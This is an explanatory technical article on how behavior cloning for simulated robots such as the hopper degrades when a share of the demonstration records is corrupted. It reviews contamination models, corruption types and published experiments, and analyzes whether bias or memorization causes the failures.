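# Behavior Cloning from Corrupted Demonstrations: How It Fails and Why

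## What is behavior cloning, and what counts as corrupted data?

Behavior cloning trains a controller from examples. Someone records the situations an expert faces and the action the expert takes in each, then fits a model to those records by supervised learning, the same procedure that trains an image classifier on labelled photographs. The expert can be a person or another program. Behavior cloning belongs to imitation learning, the family of methods that learn from demonstrations instead of rewards. It is about the simplest of these methods, because training needs only the records and no further contact with the machine to be controlled. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, credit it to Pomerleau's ALVINN, a 1988 neural network for driving a land vehicle.

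Roboticists use behavior cloning heavily today. People steer robots by remote control (teleoperation), and the recordings become training data. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists such recordings as suitable for behavior cloning and for fine-tuning a robot's skills. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) draws on more than 200,000 hours of data collection across more than 20,000 tasks. Some records in a collection that large will be wrong, and plain behavior cloning gives them the same weight as the correct ones.

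### A running example

The hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that researchers use as a standard test. Its state is a list of numbers (11 in MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Hopper*) that gives the positions of the body parts, then their velocities. Its action is three torques, one each at the thigh, leg and foot. Each torque lies between -1 and 1 in the documentation of Gym, a library of test environments. Liu and colleagues ran their hopper in PyBullet, a different physics simulator, with the same action limits.

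At step t the controller receives the state s_t and outputs an action a_t, and the simulator computes the next state s_{t+1}. The policy π is the rule that turns states into actions. It may give a single action for each state or a probability distribution π(a|s) over actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one run. Under the default settings of Gymnasium, Gym's successor, a run ends after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the hopper falls or its torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees).

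The simulator also gives a reward at every step. In Gym's hopper, this includes a fixed amount for staying upright and an amount that grows with forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. The total over one run is the return. A hopper that falls at step 200 loses the reward from the other 800 steps, so falling greatly lowers the return. Behavior cloning doesn't use the reward during training. Liu and colleagues withheld it from the learner and used it only to score the finished policy.

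### The two training objectives

Call the data set D, with N pairs (s_i, a_i). In most of their experiments Liu and colleagues used N = 60,000, which is sixty full runs of 1,000 steps. The usual textbook objective is the average negative log-likelihood:

L_NLL(π) = -(1/N) Σ log π(a_i | s_i)

It is small when the policy assigns high probability to the actions in the file. The other common objective is the mean squared error, for a network μ that outputs one action per state:

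L_MSE(μ) = (1/N) Σ ‖a_i - μ(s_i)‖²

For one kind of policy these are the same objective. Let the policy be a Gaussian distribution centred on μ(s), with the same fixed variance σ² in every state and every torque. The logarithm cancels the exponential in the Gaussian density, which leaves

-log π(a|s) = ‖a - μ(s)‖² / (2σ²) + c

where c depends only on σ and on the number of torques. Averaging over the data gives L_NLL = L_MSE / (2σ²) + c. Neither the positive factor nor the constant depends on μ, so the μ that minimizes one also minimizes the other. For example, if the file has a thigh torque of 0.4 and the network outputs 0.1, the squared error is 0.09, and with σ = 0.5 the contribution to the log-likelihood loss is 0.18 plus a constant.

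This equivalence matters because Liu and colleagues state their problem with the first objective and train their networks with the second. It fails if the network also learns a separate σ for each state, because the network can then raise σ where the records disagree, which shrinks the penalty for missing any of them. With σ fixed, each unit of squared error gets the same penalty whether the record is right or wrong. Squared-error training converges to the average recorded action at each state (the conditional mean), unless the network is flexible enough to fit individual bad records.

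### Two models of contamination

To say how much bad data a method can stand, one needs a model of how the bad data got in. The older model comes from robust statistics. Huber (1992), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, a reprint of a 1964 paper, studied how to estimate the centre of a normal distribution when some of the sample comes from elsewhere. In Huber's model every record comes from the mixture

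(1 - ε)P + εZ

where P is the clean distribution, Z is any other distribution and ε is the corruption fraction. One can picture a biased coin. For each record, with probability ε, the coin sends the draw to Z instead of P. Z can be as nasty as one likes, but it cannot respond to the particular clean records that turned up.

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses a stronger model, in which an adversary inspects n clean samples and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. Liu and colleagues adapt this model to imitation learning in their Definition 2.1. The expert's policy generates N state-action pairs, and an adversary then picks any ε-fraction of them, with ε below 0.5, and overwrites them with arbitrary values. The adversary represents the worst case, so a guarantee that holds against it also covers accidental corruption,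 such as from a broken sensor.

Suppose the hopper expert rarely pitches forward, and only 2 percent of the records show it catching itself. With ε = 0.02, the strong adversary can overwrite all of those records, leaving no example of the correct response. At the same ε, random corruption under Huber's model would spoil only about one in fifty of them.

*Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes that Huber's model fixes the number of bad records only on average, while the strong model caps it. The difference hardly matters for data sets of this size. With 60,000 pairs and ε = 0.1, the average is 6,000 bad records and the standard deviation is about 73. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) states more generally that, except with negligible probability, a strong adversary with a very slightly larger ε can reproduce anything Huber's model generates.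 A method that works under the strong model therefore also works under Huber's.

Neither model fits demonstrations perfectly, because both assume independent samples and the steps of a trajectory depend on one another, as Liu and colleagues note. The corruption in their experiments is also much milder than their definition allows. They corrupted randomly chosen records and changed only the actions, but the hopper's return still fell drastically once ε reached 0.2.

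### Why most of the data has to be clean

Suppose half of the hopper records come from an expert that hops forward and the other half from an equally competent controller that hops backward. Which half counts as corrupted depends on which direction we want the hopper to go, but the file is the same either way. No algorithm can therefore determine from the file alone which half to copy, and more data of the same kind would not help.

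In Diakonikolas and Kane's general argument, if the clean fraction α is below one half, an adversary can arrange the data into roughly 1/α clusters, each of which looks like clean data with a different mean. Even a learner that knew the exact distribution of the samples could not tell which cluster was real. When the corrupted fraction ε is below 0.5, there are too few corrupted samples to form a fake cluster as large as the clean data.

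A clean majority does not guarantee an exact answer. For a Gaussian with unknown mean, Diakonikolas and Kane show that an error proportional to ε remains no matter how large the sample is, even under Huber's weaker model. Two Gaussians whose means differ by about ε can produce the same mixture with the right contamination added to each, so no amount of data is enough to distinguish them.

Even when most records in the whole file are correct, most of the records for a particular state can still be wrong, and a policy has to choose its action state by state. If 10 percent of the hopper records are wrong, and all of them are in the forward-tilting states that make up 15 percent of the file, then two thirds of the records for those states are wrong. Random corruption will not concentrate errors this way at any scale that matters, but the strong adversary can, and so could a sensor that fails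 only when the robot leans.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) sets out two options for learning without a clean majority: settle for a short list of candidate answers, at least one of them good, or use a small set of trusted records to choose among them. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, take the second option. They set aside 20 percent of the expert trajectories as a verified reference set and use it to weight the rest, which lets them test corruption fractions up to 1. Plain behavior cloning has no reference set. In that case, ε below 0.5 makes recovery possible for some method but does not guarantee that simple averaging will achieve it.

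### Kinds of corruption

The same ε can describe very different damage, so it helps to ask which field of the record is wrong, what ε counts, how the wrong value relates to the true one, and whether the mistake is only in the recorded data or actually happened during the demonstration.

A stored step usually has four fields: state, action, reward and next state. Pandian and Baheri corrupt each in turn.

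| Field | What Pandian and Baheri do to it | Does it appear in the behavior cloning loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 times the typical action range, then clip to the allowed limits | Yes |
| State | Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 times that of each feature | Yes |
| Next state | Shuffle the next states in the later part of the trajectory | No |
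| Reward | Flip the sign of every positive reward | No |

The last column follows from the two objectives above, which contain only s_i and a_i. If only the reward or next-state field is corrupted and the random seed stays the same, plain behavior cloning returns exactly the same policy. Many papers on corrupted data concern offline reinforcement learning, whose methods learn from recorded rewards and transitions and so can suffer from corruption that doesn't affect behavior cloning.

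One published result seems to contradict this. Pandian and Baheri report that ordinary behavior cloning lost 40 to 50 percent of its performance when they shuffled next states in every trajectory. The loss as they write it cannot produce that drop. The likeliest explanation is a matter of storage. In a trajectory, the next state of one step is also the current state of the following step, and if the program keeps a single list of states, shuffling the "next" ones scrambles the inputs as well. That would make it state corruption under another name. Their paper does not settle the matter, so the figure is poor evidence that behavior cloning depends on next states. (Rewards can get in by a side door too, if someone uses them to decide which trajectories to keep before training starts.)

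Studies also differ in the unit they corrupt. Liu and colleagues corrupt single pairs, while Pandian and Baheri corrupt whole trajectories. Corrupting 10 percent of pairs at random puts about 100 wrong records in every 1,000-step run, whereas corrupting 10 percent of trajectories leaves nine runs in ten clean. When runs vary in length, the share of bad trajectories can also differ from the share of bad pairs. If a dataset has 90 good runs of 1,000 steps and 10 bad runs in which the hopper falls after 100 steps, the bad runs are 10 percent of the trajectories but about 1 percent of the pairs.

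Replacement corruption replaces the recorded action with another value. Liu and colleagues either set the torques to the limits of -1 or 1 or draw them uniformly from between those limits. Additive corruption adds noise to the recorded value, so the record still carries some information about the true one. Large additive noise can act much like replacement, however. If the typical action range in Pandian and Baheri's recipe means the full width from -1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.6, and a true torque of zero is clipped to one of the limits more than half the time. Either type of corruption is directed if its errors pull the learned action in a consistent wrong direction instead of canceling on average.

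People most often skip the distinction between errors made by the expert and errors made by the recording system. Liu and colleagues mention both, noting that a recording system can contaminate the data of an expert who made no mistake. If the expert applies a thigh torque of 0.4 but the system records -1, that is a recording error. The real hopper received 0.4 and kept hopping, so all the later states in the file come from a healthy run. If the expert really applies -1, that is a demonstrator error, and the hopper lurches. The following records show a tilted torso and either a recovery or a fall, states that a flawless expert might never have visited. The wrong entry is the same in both files, but the data around it differ.

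### How bad records arise on real robots

Both origins are common in practice. The Maniformer team describes two recording errors. The first is timestamp offsets, which pair a state with an action from a different moment. The second is joint-zero miscalibration. A robot measures each joint angle from a stored zero position, and if that zero is off, the same reading corresponds to different physical poses on different robots or in different sessions. In the terms above, miscalibration is additive corruption of the state. It lasts for whole trajectories, whereas most simulated tests scatter bad pairs at random.

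Demonstrator errors often start with delay. If the video lags behind the robot, the operator notices an overshoot late, pauses, and then corrects it. The Maniformer team found that filters that take under a millisecond to compute can add more than 200 milliseconds of lag to the motion. Inexperience has similar effects. According to *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026), novices often complete the task with inefficient motion, repeated corrections or joints close to their limits. Since these attempts succeed, throwing out failed demonstrations does not remove them.

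Some demonstrations, though, are mediocre without being corrupted. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) compared behavior cloning on simulated demonstrations from better and worse operators. On one task with a 25-second limit, policies needed 1.55 times as much data from the worse operators to reach the same success rate. With a 100-second limit, they needed 1.11 times as much. Most of the gap came from policies that finished late, as the worse operators had, so those operators' actions were mostly slow rather than wrong.

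## How far does performance fall as the corrupted share rises?

On a real robot, it is hard to measure how much wrong records reduce performance because nobody knows exactly which ones are wrong. In a simulator, a researcher can start from clean demonstrations, overwrite a known share of the actions and train the same network on both versions. Liu and colleagues did this in January 2022, in what appears to be the earliest such controlled test for behavior cloning. Cloning matched the expert on all four of their simulated robots when the data was clean, but fell short on every one when 10 or 20 percent of the actions were overwritten.

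### How the experiment worked

Besides the hopper, the robots were Walker2D (a two-legged walker), HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane) and Ant (a four-legged robot). The demonstrations came from controllers that other people had trained with Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and published for use with the software library Stable-Baselines3. Liu and colleagues call these experts "presumably optimal". Each cloned policy's return is compared with that of the controller it copies, so it hardly matters here whether the controllers really were optimal.

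For each robot, the researchers fixed the dataset at 60,000 state-action pairs and picked a fraction ε of them at random, with ε at 0, 2, 5, 10, 15 or 20 percent. They replaced the action in each picked pair with a wrong one and left the state as recorded. At 20 percent, 12,000 pairs had a wrong action. This replacement corruption imitates a recording error.

The wrong actions came in two versions, boundary (-1 or +1 with equal chance) and uniform (anywhere in between). The boundary version is harsher because its expected squared error is larger. If a replacement X that averages zero takes the place of an expert torque a, the expected squared error is Var(X) + a². Var(X) is 1 for boundary replacements and 1/3 for uniform ones. On average, a boundary replacement therefore adds three times as much squared error as a uniform one when the expert's torque is zero, and 1.5 times as much (2 against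 4/3) when the torque is at a limit.

Liu and colleagues say they chose these values to have the maximum effect while being hard to detect. It is reasonable to call them hard to detect, since every replacement is within the legal range and would pass a simple range check. The claim of maximum effect is too strong, because replacements with random signs partly cancel each other, and a constant +1 would usually pull the learned torque further from the right value.

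The network had three hidden layers of 500 units each, or just over half a million weights. Training minimized the squared error over 200 passes through the data (epochs), with no penalty on large weights. With that many weights and only 60,000 training pairs, the network may well be able to fit some of the bad records individually.

Every five epochs, the researchers ran the current policy 20 times in the simulator and recorded the mean and standard deviation of the return. The main baseline was the same network trained on the same number of clean pairs. They also trained their own robust algorithm on the corrupted files. Its return stayed close to the expert's, so the files still contained enough information to recover the expert's behavior.

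### The size of the fall

Liu and colleagues plot the returns as curves but don't tabulate them or say in the text how large the fall is. They write that the hopper's return "drops drastically" as ε rises, and they report the same for the other three robots and for both kinds of replacement. They don't rank the robots or give the value of ε at which each one starts to fail.

The plot axes at least show the scale of the returns. The table lists the lowest and highest marks on each axis. Its last column, taken from a separate table of training times, shows how long cloning from clean data took to first reach 95 percent of the expert's return.

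| Robot | Marks on the return axis (read from a figure) | Time for clean cloning to reach 95% of expert |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0 to 3,000 | 88 seconds |
| Walker2D | 0 to 2,500 | 159 seconds |
| HalfCheetah | -1,000 to 3,000 | 174 seconds |
| Ant | 500 to 3,500 (boundary), 500 to 3,000 (uniform) | 49 seconds |

The HalfCheetah axis extends well below zero, so the total reward of some policies, or at least part of the spread around it, was probably negative. Those policies may not include plain behavior cloning, because the plot also includes an older method that reweights suspicious records. The lowest mark on the Ant axis is 500, which suggests that no method fell to zero. This may be because a four-legged robot is harder to tip over than a one-legged robot.

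The plots of return against training time cover only the boundary version at 10 and 20 percent. On all four robots, cloning from the corrupted file did not converge to the expert's level within the 200 epochs. Slow learning is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, since cloning from clean data took less than three minutes on half of a modest graphics processor.

For the boundary version, then, the failure begins at or below 10 percent corruption. The paper's text makes no separate claim about 2 or 5 percent. This omission is unfortunate for anyone who collects robot data, because a carefully managed collection seems much more likely to have an error rate of a few percent than one of 20 percent.

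### More data did not help

Liu and colleagues tested whether collecting more data helps when the data set is noisy. They fixed ε at 15 percent, with boundary replacements, and trained on 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 pairs, equivalent to 5 to 80 full demonstrations of 1,000 steps each.

Cloning needed very few clean pairs to match the expert. When the data was corrupted, a larger dataset did not improve performance, which was still below the expert's at 80,000 pairs.

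At ε = 0.15, the file of 80,000 pairs contains 68,000 correct pairs and 12,000 wrong ones. The policy trained on it failed, even though 60,000 clean pairs were enough to match the expert in the first experiment. Cloning would presumably have worked if someone had deleted the 12,000 wrong pairs. The damage therefore comes from the wrong pairs and has little to do with a shortage of correct ones.

The flat result also rules out the idea that the wrong records only add scatter that averages out in a large enough sample. If that were true, the return should have climbed toward the expert's as the data grew from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs, because 16 times as much data should cut ordinary sampling error to about a quarter. Either the average that the network is learning is itself wrong, or the network isn't averaging properly.

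All the policies trained for 200 epochs, so if the number of pairs per update stayed the same, the policy with 16 times as much data also received 16 times as many updates. That would make it hard to separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training. A cleaner test would hold the number of updates fixed, or at least report it alongside the amount of data.

Because cloning needed so little clean data, Liu and colleagues suggest that compounding error, where a small mistake leads to a bad state and then to a larger mistake, may be less of a problem on these robots. That seems fair for the small mistakes of a policy trained on clean data. It may not hold for the larger mistakes of a policy trained on corrupted data, and the collapse in return gives some reason to doubt that it does.

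### How far to trust the result

The shaded bands around the curves show one standard deviation over 20 runs of a policy in the simulator. They show how much a trained policy's return varies from run to run, not how much the result would change if someone retrained the network with a different random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Liu and colleagues don't state how many times they trained each policy.

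In a note on the training plots, they attribute the difference between two curves of the same color, one in the 10 percent plot and one in the 20 percent plot, to a different random seed. These are presumably the clean-data curves, which don't depend on ε and should otherwise be identical. If so, changing the seed made a visible difference even without corruption. An unlucky seed probably doesn't explain a failure that appears on four robots, with two kinds of replacement and several data sizes. But the exact shape of any one curve, such as whether the return falls steadily or suddenly between 5 and 10 percent, is much less reliable.

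The range of conditions is also narrow, with one network size, one training length, and no weight penalty that might have discouraged the network from fitting individual bad records. Plain cloning was the baseline for a new algorithm, so the experimenters had little reason to look for settings that would improve it. The corruption is synthetic and affects single pairs at random, unlike the errors from a miscalibrated joint.

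Some details needed to repeat the work are also missing or unclear. The description doesn't specify whether the random sign in the boundary version applies to each torque separately or to the whole action. For the hopper's three torques, separate signs give eight possible wrong actions, while a shared sign gives two. The settings include an entropy coefficient, which normally rewards a policy for randomness and has no obvious role in squared-error training.

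Finally, they measured only the return and did not report how far the learned torques were from the expert's. A large fall in return could come from a policy that is badly wrong everywhere, or from one that is slightly wrong on a robot where small errors greatly reduce the return. These experiments do not show which is the case.

### Related experiments

A limited search found no independent replication from 2025 or 2026. Several other experiments come close, but each changes something important.

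*ABC* (2022) also used a hopper, but in a different simulator, the DeepMind Control Suite, where the maximum return is 1,000. It combined 200 trajectories from an expert that averaged 639 with 100 from a random policy that averaged 0.39. Behavior cloning on the mixture earned no meaningful reward. A third of the trajectories were bad, well above the 20 percent at which Liu and colleagues stopped. The robot actually carried out the random actions, so these are demonstrator errors.

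Pandian and Baheri corrupt between 20 and 100 percent of trajectories, adding noise to whole trajectories instead of replacing single actions. Of the four fields they corrupted, noise in the actions did the most harm, while noise in the states caused a more gradual decline. With noisy actions in every HalfCheetah trajectory, plain cloning's return fell to about 2,500, while their method, which also used verified trajectories, stayed above 10,000. Their HalfCheetah returns are on a different scale from those in the table above, so the 2,500 can't be compared with the expert returns there.

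The most detailed numbers come from Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*. They corrupted 30 percent of the steps by adding random noise of up to one standard deviation of the affected value. Their main results cover behavior cloning on nine tasks, with four training seeds each, but don't include its score on clean data.

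The table's clean baseline comes from runs in which only the rewards were corrupted. Behavior cloning doesn't use rewards, so its scores in those runs should be the same as on clean data. As expected, its averages are identical whether the reward noise is random or chosen to do harm, whereas the averages of methods that use rewards change. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert, and the ± is the spread over training seeds.

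| Task | Only rewards corrupted (in effect, clean) | 30% of actions corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.4 ± 0.2 | 0.8 ± 0.3 |
| Hopper | 19.7 ± 2.8 | 18.3 ± 2.4 |
| Walker2D | 9.7 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 1.4 |
| Kitchen, complete | 36.0 ± 11.5 | 3.5 ± 2.0 |
| Kitchen, partial | 34.1 ± 1.4 | 29.9 ± 3.0 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 38.9 ± 1.4 | 34.9 ± 3.8 |
| Hand: open a door | 76.0 ± 5.9 | 45.0 ± 15.4 |
| Hand: use a hammer | 97.1 ± 8.3 | 76.4 ± 15.2 |
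| Hand: move a ball | 36.1 ± 8.6 | 26.0 ± 10.4 |

The average score falls by about a third, from 38.9 to 26.6, but the loss varies enormously between tasks. Adding noise in the same way reduced behavior cloning's score by nine tenths on one kitchen task and by only about a tenth on the other two.

The hopper's score barely moved, but it was low to begin with. For the three walking and running robots, Xu and colleagues used a small sample of recordings from a controller that was still learning. Cloning from such data gives a poor policy even without corruption, so the scores had little room to fall. The hand tasks better show how corruption affects a policy that works. Cloning lost 31 points on the door task and about 21 on the hammer task. It also lost 10 points on the ball task, but with only four seeds, that drop could be chance.

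The spread between training seeds also grew on all three hand tasks when the actions were noisy. On the door task it rose from 5.9 to 15.4 points, so a single policy trained on those corrupted data could easily have scored near 30 or near 60. Those two scores would lead to quite different conclusions about how much the corruption matters.

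## What does a corrupted fraction do to the policy that is learned?

Wrong records can damage a behavior cloning policy in two ways. They can shift the average action that squared-error training converges to, or the network can fit individual wrong records instead of averaging over them. Either can keep the return low however much data one collects, so a drop in return doesn't show which one happened. One can tell them apart by the policy's actions, which are wrong by a predictable amount if the average has shifted, but right in most states and badly wrong in some if the network has memorized wrong records.

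### The shifted average

Take a single state in which the expert always applies the torque a*. Suppose a share ε of the records for that state contains some other value Z instead. If a is the recorded torque and the network outputs m, the expected squared error is

E[(a - m)²] = Var(a) + (E[a] - m)²

Only the last term depends on m, and it vanishes when m equals the average recorded torque. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the learned action is therefore

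m = (1 - ε)a* + εE[Z]

and its error is ε(E[Z] - a*). The error grows in proportion to ε and to the distance between the average wrong value and the right one. The spread of the wrong values has no effect on it.

Suppose the correct thigh torque is 0.6 and the corrupted fraction ε is 0.2. If the wrong entries are -1 or +1 with equal chance, they average zero, and the policy learns 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If they are all -1, it learns 0.48 - 0.2 = 0.28. The same number of bad records causes almost three times as much error when they all have the same sign (0.32 against 0.12).

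Wrong torques spread evenly between -1 and 1 also average zero, so they give 0.48 too. With unlimited data, the boundary and uniform versions of the corruption that Liu and colleagues used would produce the same policy, despite their different variances. That policy outputs the expert's torque multiplied by 1 - ε. A torque of zero stays at zero and a torque of 1 becomes 0.8, so the hopper pushes at the right moments but too weakly.

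The formula applies to each state separately, where ε is the share of wrong records for that state. In the earlier example, all the errors fall in the forward-tilting states, and two thirds of the records for those states are wrong. If the wrong records contain a random ±1, the learned torque in those states drops from 0.6 to 0.2, while the rest of the policy stays almost the same.

### Noise added to the right value

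When additive noise n affects a share ε of the records, the average becomes a* + εE[n]. If the noise averages zero, the policy still learns 0.6, even if the noise is large and affects every record. A constant offset doesn't cancel, so adding 0.4 to a fifth of the records moves the learned torque by 0.08.

Clipping noisy actions to the legal range makes zero-mean noise pull the learned action toward zero, much as replacement does. A torque of 0.6 is closer to the upper limit than to the lower one, so clipping removes more from the top than from the bottom. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1.6, the size that Pandian and Baheri's recipe may imply, the noisy records of a 0.6 torque average only about 0.28 after clipping. The policy then learns about 0.54 if a fifth of the records are affected, and about 0.28 if all of them are.

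An experiment with a simulated robot arm shows how much direction matters. Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, trained behavior cloning on 10,000 state-action pairs for picking up an object and raising it to a target. Each recorded state and each recorded action independently had a 0.2 probability of receiving noise with a standard deviation of 1/6, so about 36 percent of the pairs contained at least one error. The table gives the success rates over five seeds.

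| Noise added to a corrupted value | Success of behavior cloning |
|---|---|
| Uniform, average zero | 74.8% ± 6.0 |
| Laplacian, average zero | 54.0% ± 7.2 |
| Gaussian, average zero | 44.4% ± 11.0 |
| Gaussian around either -0.4 or +0.4 | 45.4% ± 5.0 |
| Gaussian, shifted by +0.4 | 8.8% ± 4.3 |
| Uniform, shifted by +0.4 | 0.0% ± 0.0 |

The two Gaussian rows with displacements of 0.4 give the most useful comparison. The typical error is the same size in both, but success is about five times as high when the displacements go in both directions and cancel. This fits the action formula well, though it isn't a pure test of it, because the offset was also added to the states.

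Averages alone don't predict two of the results. Uniform noise did much less harm than Gaussian noise, although both have the same average and, by design, the same standard deviation. When half the corrupted values got Gaussian noise and half got uniform noise, success fell to 17.8 percent, lower than with either kind alone. The spread for that mixture was 12.6 points, so chance may explain some of the drop.

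### Noise in the recorded state

Zero-mean noise has a different effect when it corrupts the state. Suppose the correct torque is proportional to how far the hopper leans, a = βx, with the lean x scaled to a variance of 1, and that 30 percent of the recorded leans contain independent noise of variance 1. A straight-line fit finds the slope by dividing the covariance of the recorded lean and the torque by the variance of the recorded lean. The noise leaves the covariance at β but raises the variance to 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3, so the fitted slope is β/1.3, or about 0.77β. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation, and more data does not correct it.

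A neural network isn't limited to a straight line, so the fraction of the right torque it learns can vary with the recorded lean. If the lean and the noise are both Gaussian, one can calculate the average torque for each recorded lean. The learned torque is about 88 percent of the right one for readings near zero, but only about 63 percent for a reading three standard deviations out, because roughly three quarters of such extreme readings come from the noise. The policy therefore undercorrects most when the hopper really is leaning far over and most needs the correction.

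Shrinking the response is correct if the robot's sensors will be just as noisy in use, because noisy readings are less reliable. It is a mistake if the policy will run on accurate readings, such as when the simulator supplies the true state.

Pandian and Baheri's state noise was only 0.05 times the standard deviation of each feature. Even if it affected every record, it would shrink the slope for a single feature by only 0.25%. Because the noise was so small, the milder harm they saw from noisy states is weak evidence that policies tolerate wrong states better than wrong actions.

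Small noise can still matter when the policy relies on the difference between two similar readings. If two readings each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, their difference has a variance of only 0.02. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 on each reading adds 0.005 to that variance, which cuts the learned slope on the difference to 0.8 of its noise-free value. Joint angles and velocities move together in a repeated gait, so a robot's policy could well depend on such differences.

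A constant error in the state shifts the learned policy instead of flattening it. If a miscalibrated joint adds c to every recorded angle, but the robot running the policy is calibrated correctly, the linear policy outputs β(x - c) instead of βx, so every torque is off by βc in the same direction.

### Memorized records

Everything so far assumes that the network averages the recorded actions for similar states. But real states almost never repeat exactly, so a large network can fit each recorded action individually instead. Liu and colleagues' network had enough capacity to do this, with about half a million weights against 180,000 recorded torques in the hopper file.

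The extreme case is a policy that looks up the most similar recorded state and copies its action. In the example where the torque is 0.6 and a random ±1 replaces it in a fifth of the records, this policy outputs 0.6 four times out of five and ±1 otherwise. Its average output is still 0.48, but its mean squared error is 0.272, about nineteen times the 0.0144 of a policy that always outputs 0.48. Variance accounts for 0.258 of that error, and the remaining 0.0144 is the same squared bias as before.

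More data doesn't reduce the share of states in which the look-up policy copies a wrong action. Doubling the file halves the region of states around each record but also doubles the number of wrong records, so the share stays at ε.

Neural networks usually fall between pure averaging and pure copying. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sort training methods by what happens to their error as the amount of noisy data grows without limit. The error can approach the best possible value (benign), settle above it (tempered), or grow until the model is useless (catastrophic). In their experiments, networks trained until they fit the noise were tempered, and networks stopped early were close to benign.

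In one of those experiments, which resembles the cloning set-up, they trained a network with four layers of 500 units to output 1 for every input, using targets with added Gaussian noise. Early in training, the network's error on new inputs came close to the best possible. Later the network fitted the noise, and that error rose and settled above the optimum at a level that did not depend on the size of the training set. The task had only five input dimensions and no control loop, but the network was much the same type as Liu and colleagues'.

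Mallinar and colleagues also derive the level at which the error settles for kernel regression, which approximates the training of very wide networks. In the case corresponding to fully fitted ReLU networks, the type Liu and colleagues used, the extra squared error is about the noise variance divided by d, the number of dimensions in which the data vary. This is only a rough guide here, because the theory assumes Gaussian noise and relies on approximations. With the example's variance of 0.258, the extra error is about 0.023 for d = 11 and 0.086 for d = 3. A repeated hopping gait probably occupies fewer than 11 dimensions. Both figures exceed the squared bias of 0.0144, so by this estimate memorization would cause more of the action error than the shifted average does.

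However, fitting the wrong records is not harmful in itself. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) compares five classifiers trained on 4,096 examples, about 15 percent of them mislabeled. All five fitted virtually every training label, including the wrong ones. On new inputs, their error above the unavoidable minimum ranged from 0.1 to 13.1 percentage points. The best kept the wrong labels in a look-up table that it used only for inputs it had already seen, and took a majority vote for everything else. A full-depth decision tree did worst because each wrong label also changed its predictions for other inputs.

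For a robot, the harm depends on how far each memorized corrupted record affects the policy's actions in nearby states. The steps just before and after a corrupted one usually come from nearly the same state and have correct actions, which should keep the affected region narrow. A hopper passing through such a region would apply the wrong torque for a few steps and then return to the right one, unless it had already fallen.

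### Bias, variance and the flat curve

A network that averages over limited data also has sampling error. In the example, averaging 100 records near a state gives an error with a standard deviation of about 0.05. More data reduces this error but not the bias from replacement, directed noise or noisy states. It may not reduce memorization either if training continues until the network fits the wrong records.

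The flat curve that Liu and colleagues found at ε = 0.15 is therefore consistent with either bias or memorization. Bias would keep the curve flat because a torque of 0.6 becomes 0.51 on average at every sample size. The hopper network could also have kept memorizing at every sample size, because it has more weights than there are torques to fit, even in the file of 80,000 pairs.

Liu and colleagues tested both boundary and uniform corruption, which could help distinguish bias from memorization. If bias causes the harm, both kinds of corruption should produce the same policy. If memorization causes it, boundary corruption should do more harm, since the look-up policy's squared error is 0.272 with boundary values and 0.139 with uniform ones. But they don't compare the two returns in their text.

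The timing of the failure would also help distinguish memorization from bias. The return should rise early in training and then fall if memorization is the cause, as prediction quality did in Mallinar and colleagues' experiment, but level off below the expert's return if the cause is bias. In their text, Liu and colleagues report only that cloning failed to converge to the expert policy, which fits either pattern.

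A more direct test is to train two networks on separate halves of the file and compare their actions in the same states. If corruption shifts the average action, the shift is the same in both halves, so the networks would agree on the wrong torque. They would disagree near records they had memorized, because each half contains different records. Nikolaou uses such disagreement to choose between classifiers without any correct labels, and finds that the method can fail when the label noise is asymmetric. This is expected, because asymmetric noise can mislead both networks in the same way.

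The best evidence that corruption does more than bias the policy comes from the simulated hand tasks of Xu and colleagues. Their random noise should leave the average action unchanged apart from any clipping, yet the score on the door task fell sharply and varied much more between training seeds. A shifted average would be the same for every seed, so the larger spread suggests that each network fitted the noise differently, or that there was too little data for the noise to average out.

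Liu and colleagues replaced actions in their robot experiments, which makes some bias unavoidable, and memorization probably added to it. At ε = 0.1, the bias only reduces a torque of 0.6 to 0.54. Running the robot with the expert's torques multiplied by 0.9 would show how much this bias alone affects performance, without any training.

### Why classifiers tolerate more noise

Work on image recognition gave some reason to expect that neural networks would tolerate wrong records. In 2017, Rolnick and colleagues reported that image classifiers could still learn well when wrong labels far outnumbered the right ones. Zhang and colleagues reported the same year that deep networks can fit randomly assigned labels, so the networks had the capacity to memorize them.

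A classifier only has to pick the most likely label. Suppose random labels replace 60 percent of the originals in a ten-class dataset. The correct class still gets 46 percent of the labels (40 percent untouched and 6 percent by chance), and each other class gets 6 percent. A classifier that learns these shares exactly and picks the largest makes no mistakes. A policy trained with squared error learns the average action, so if the random actions average zero, the same corruption would make it output 0.24 instead of 0.6.

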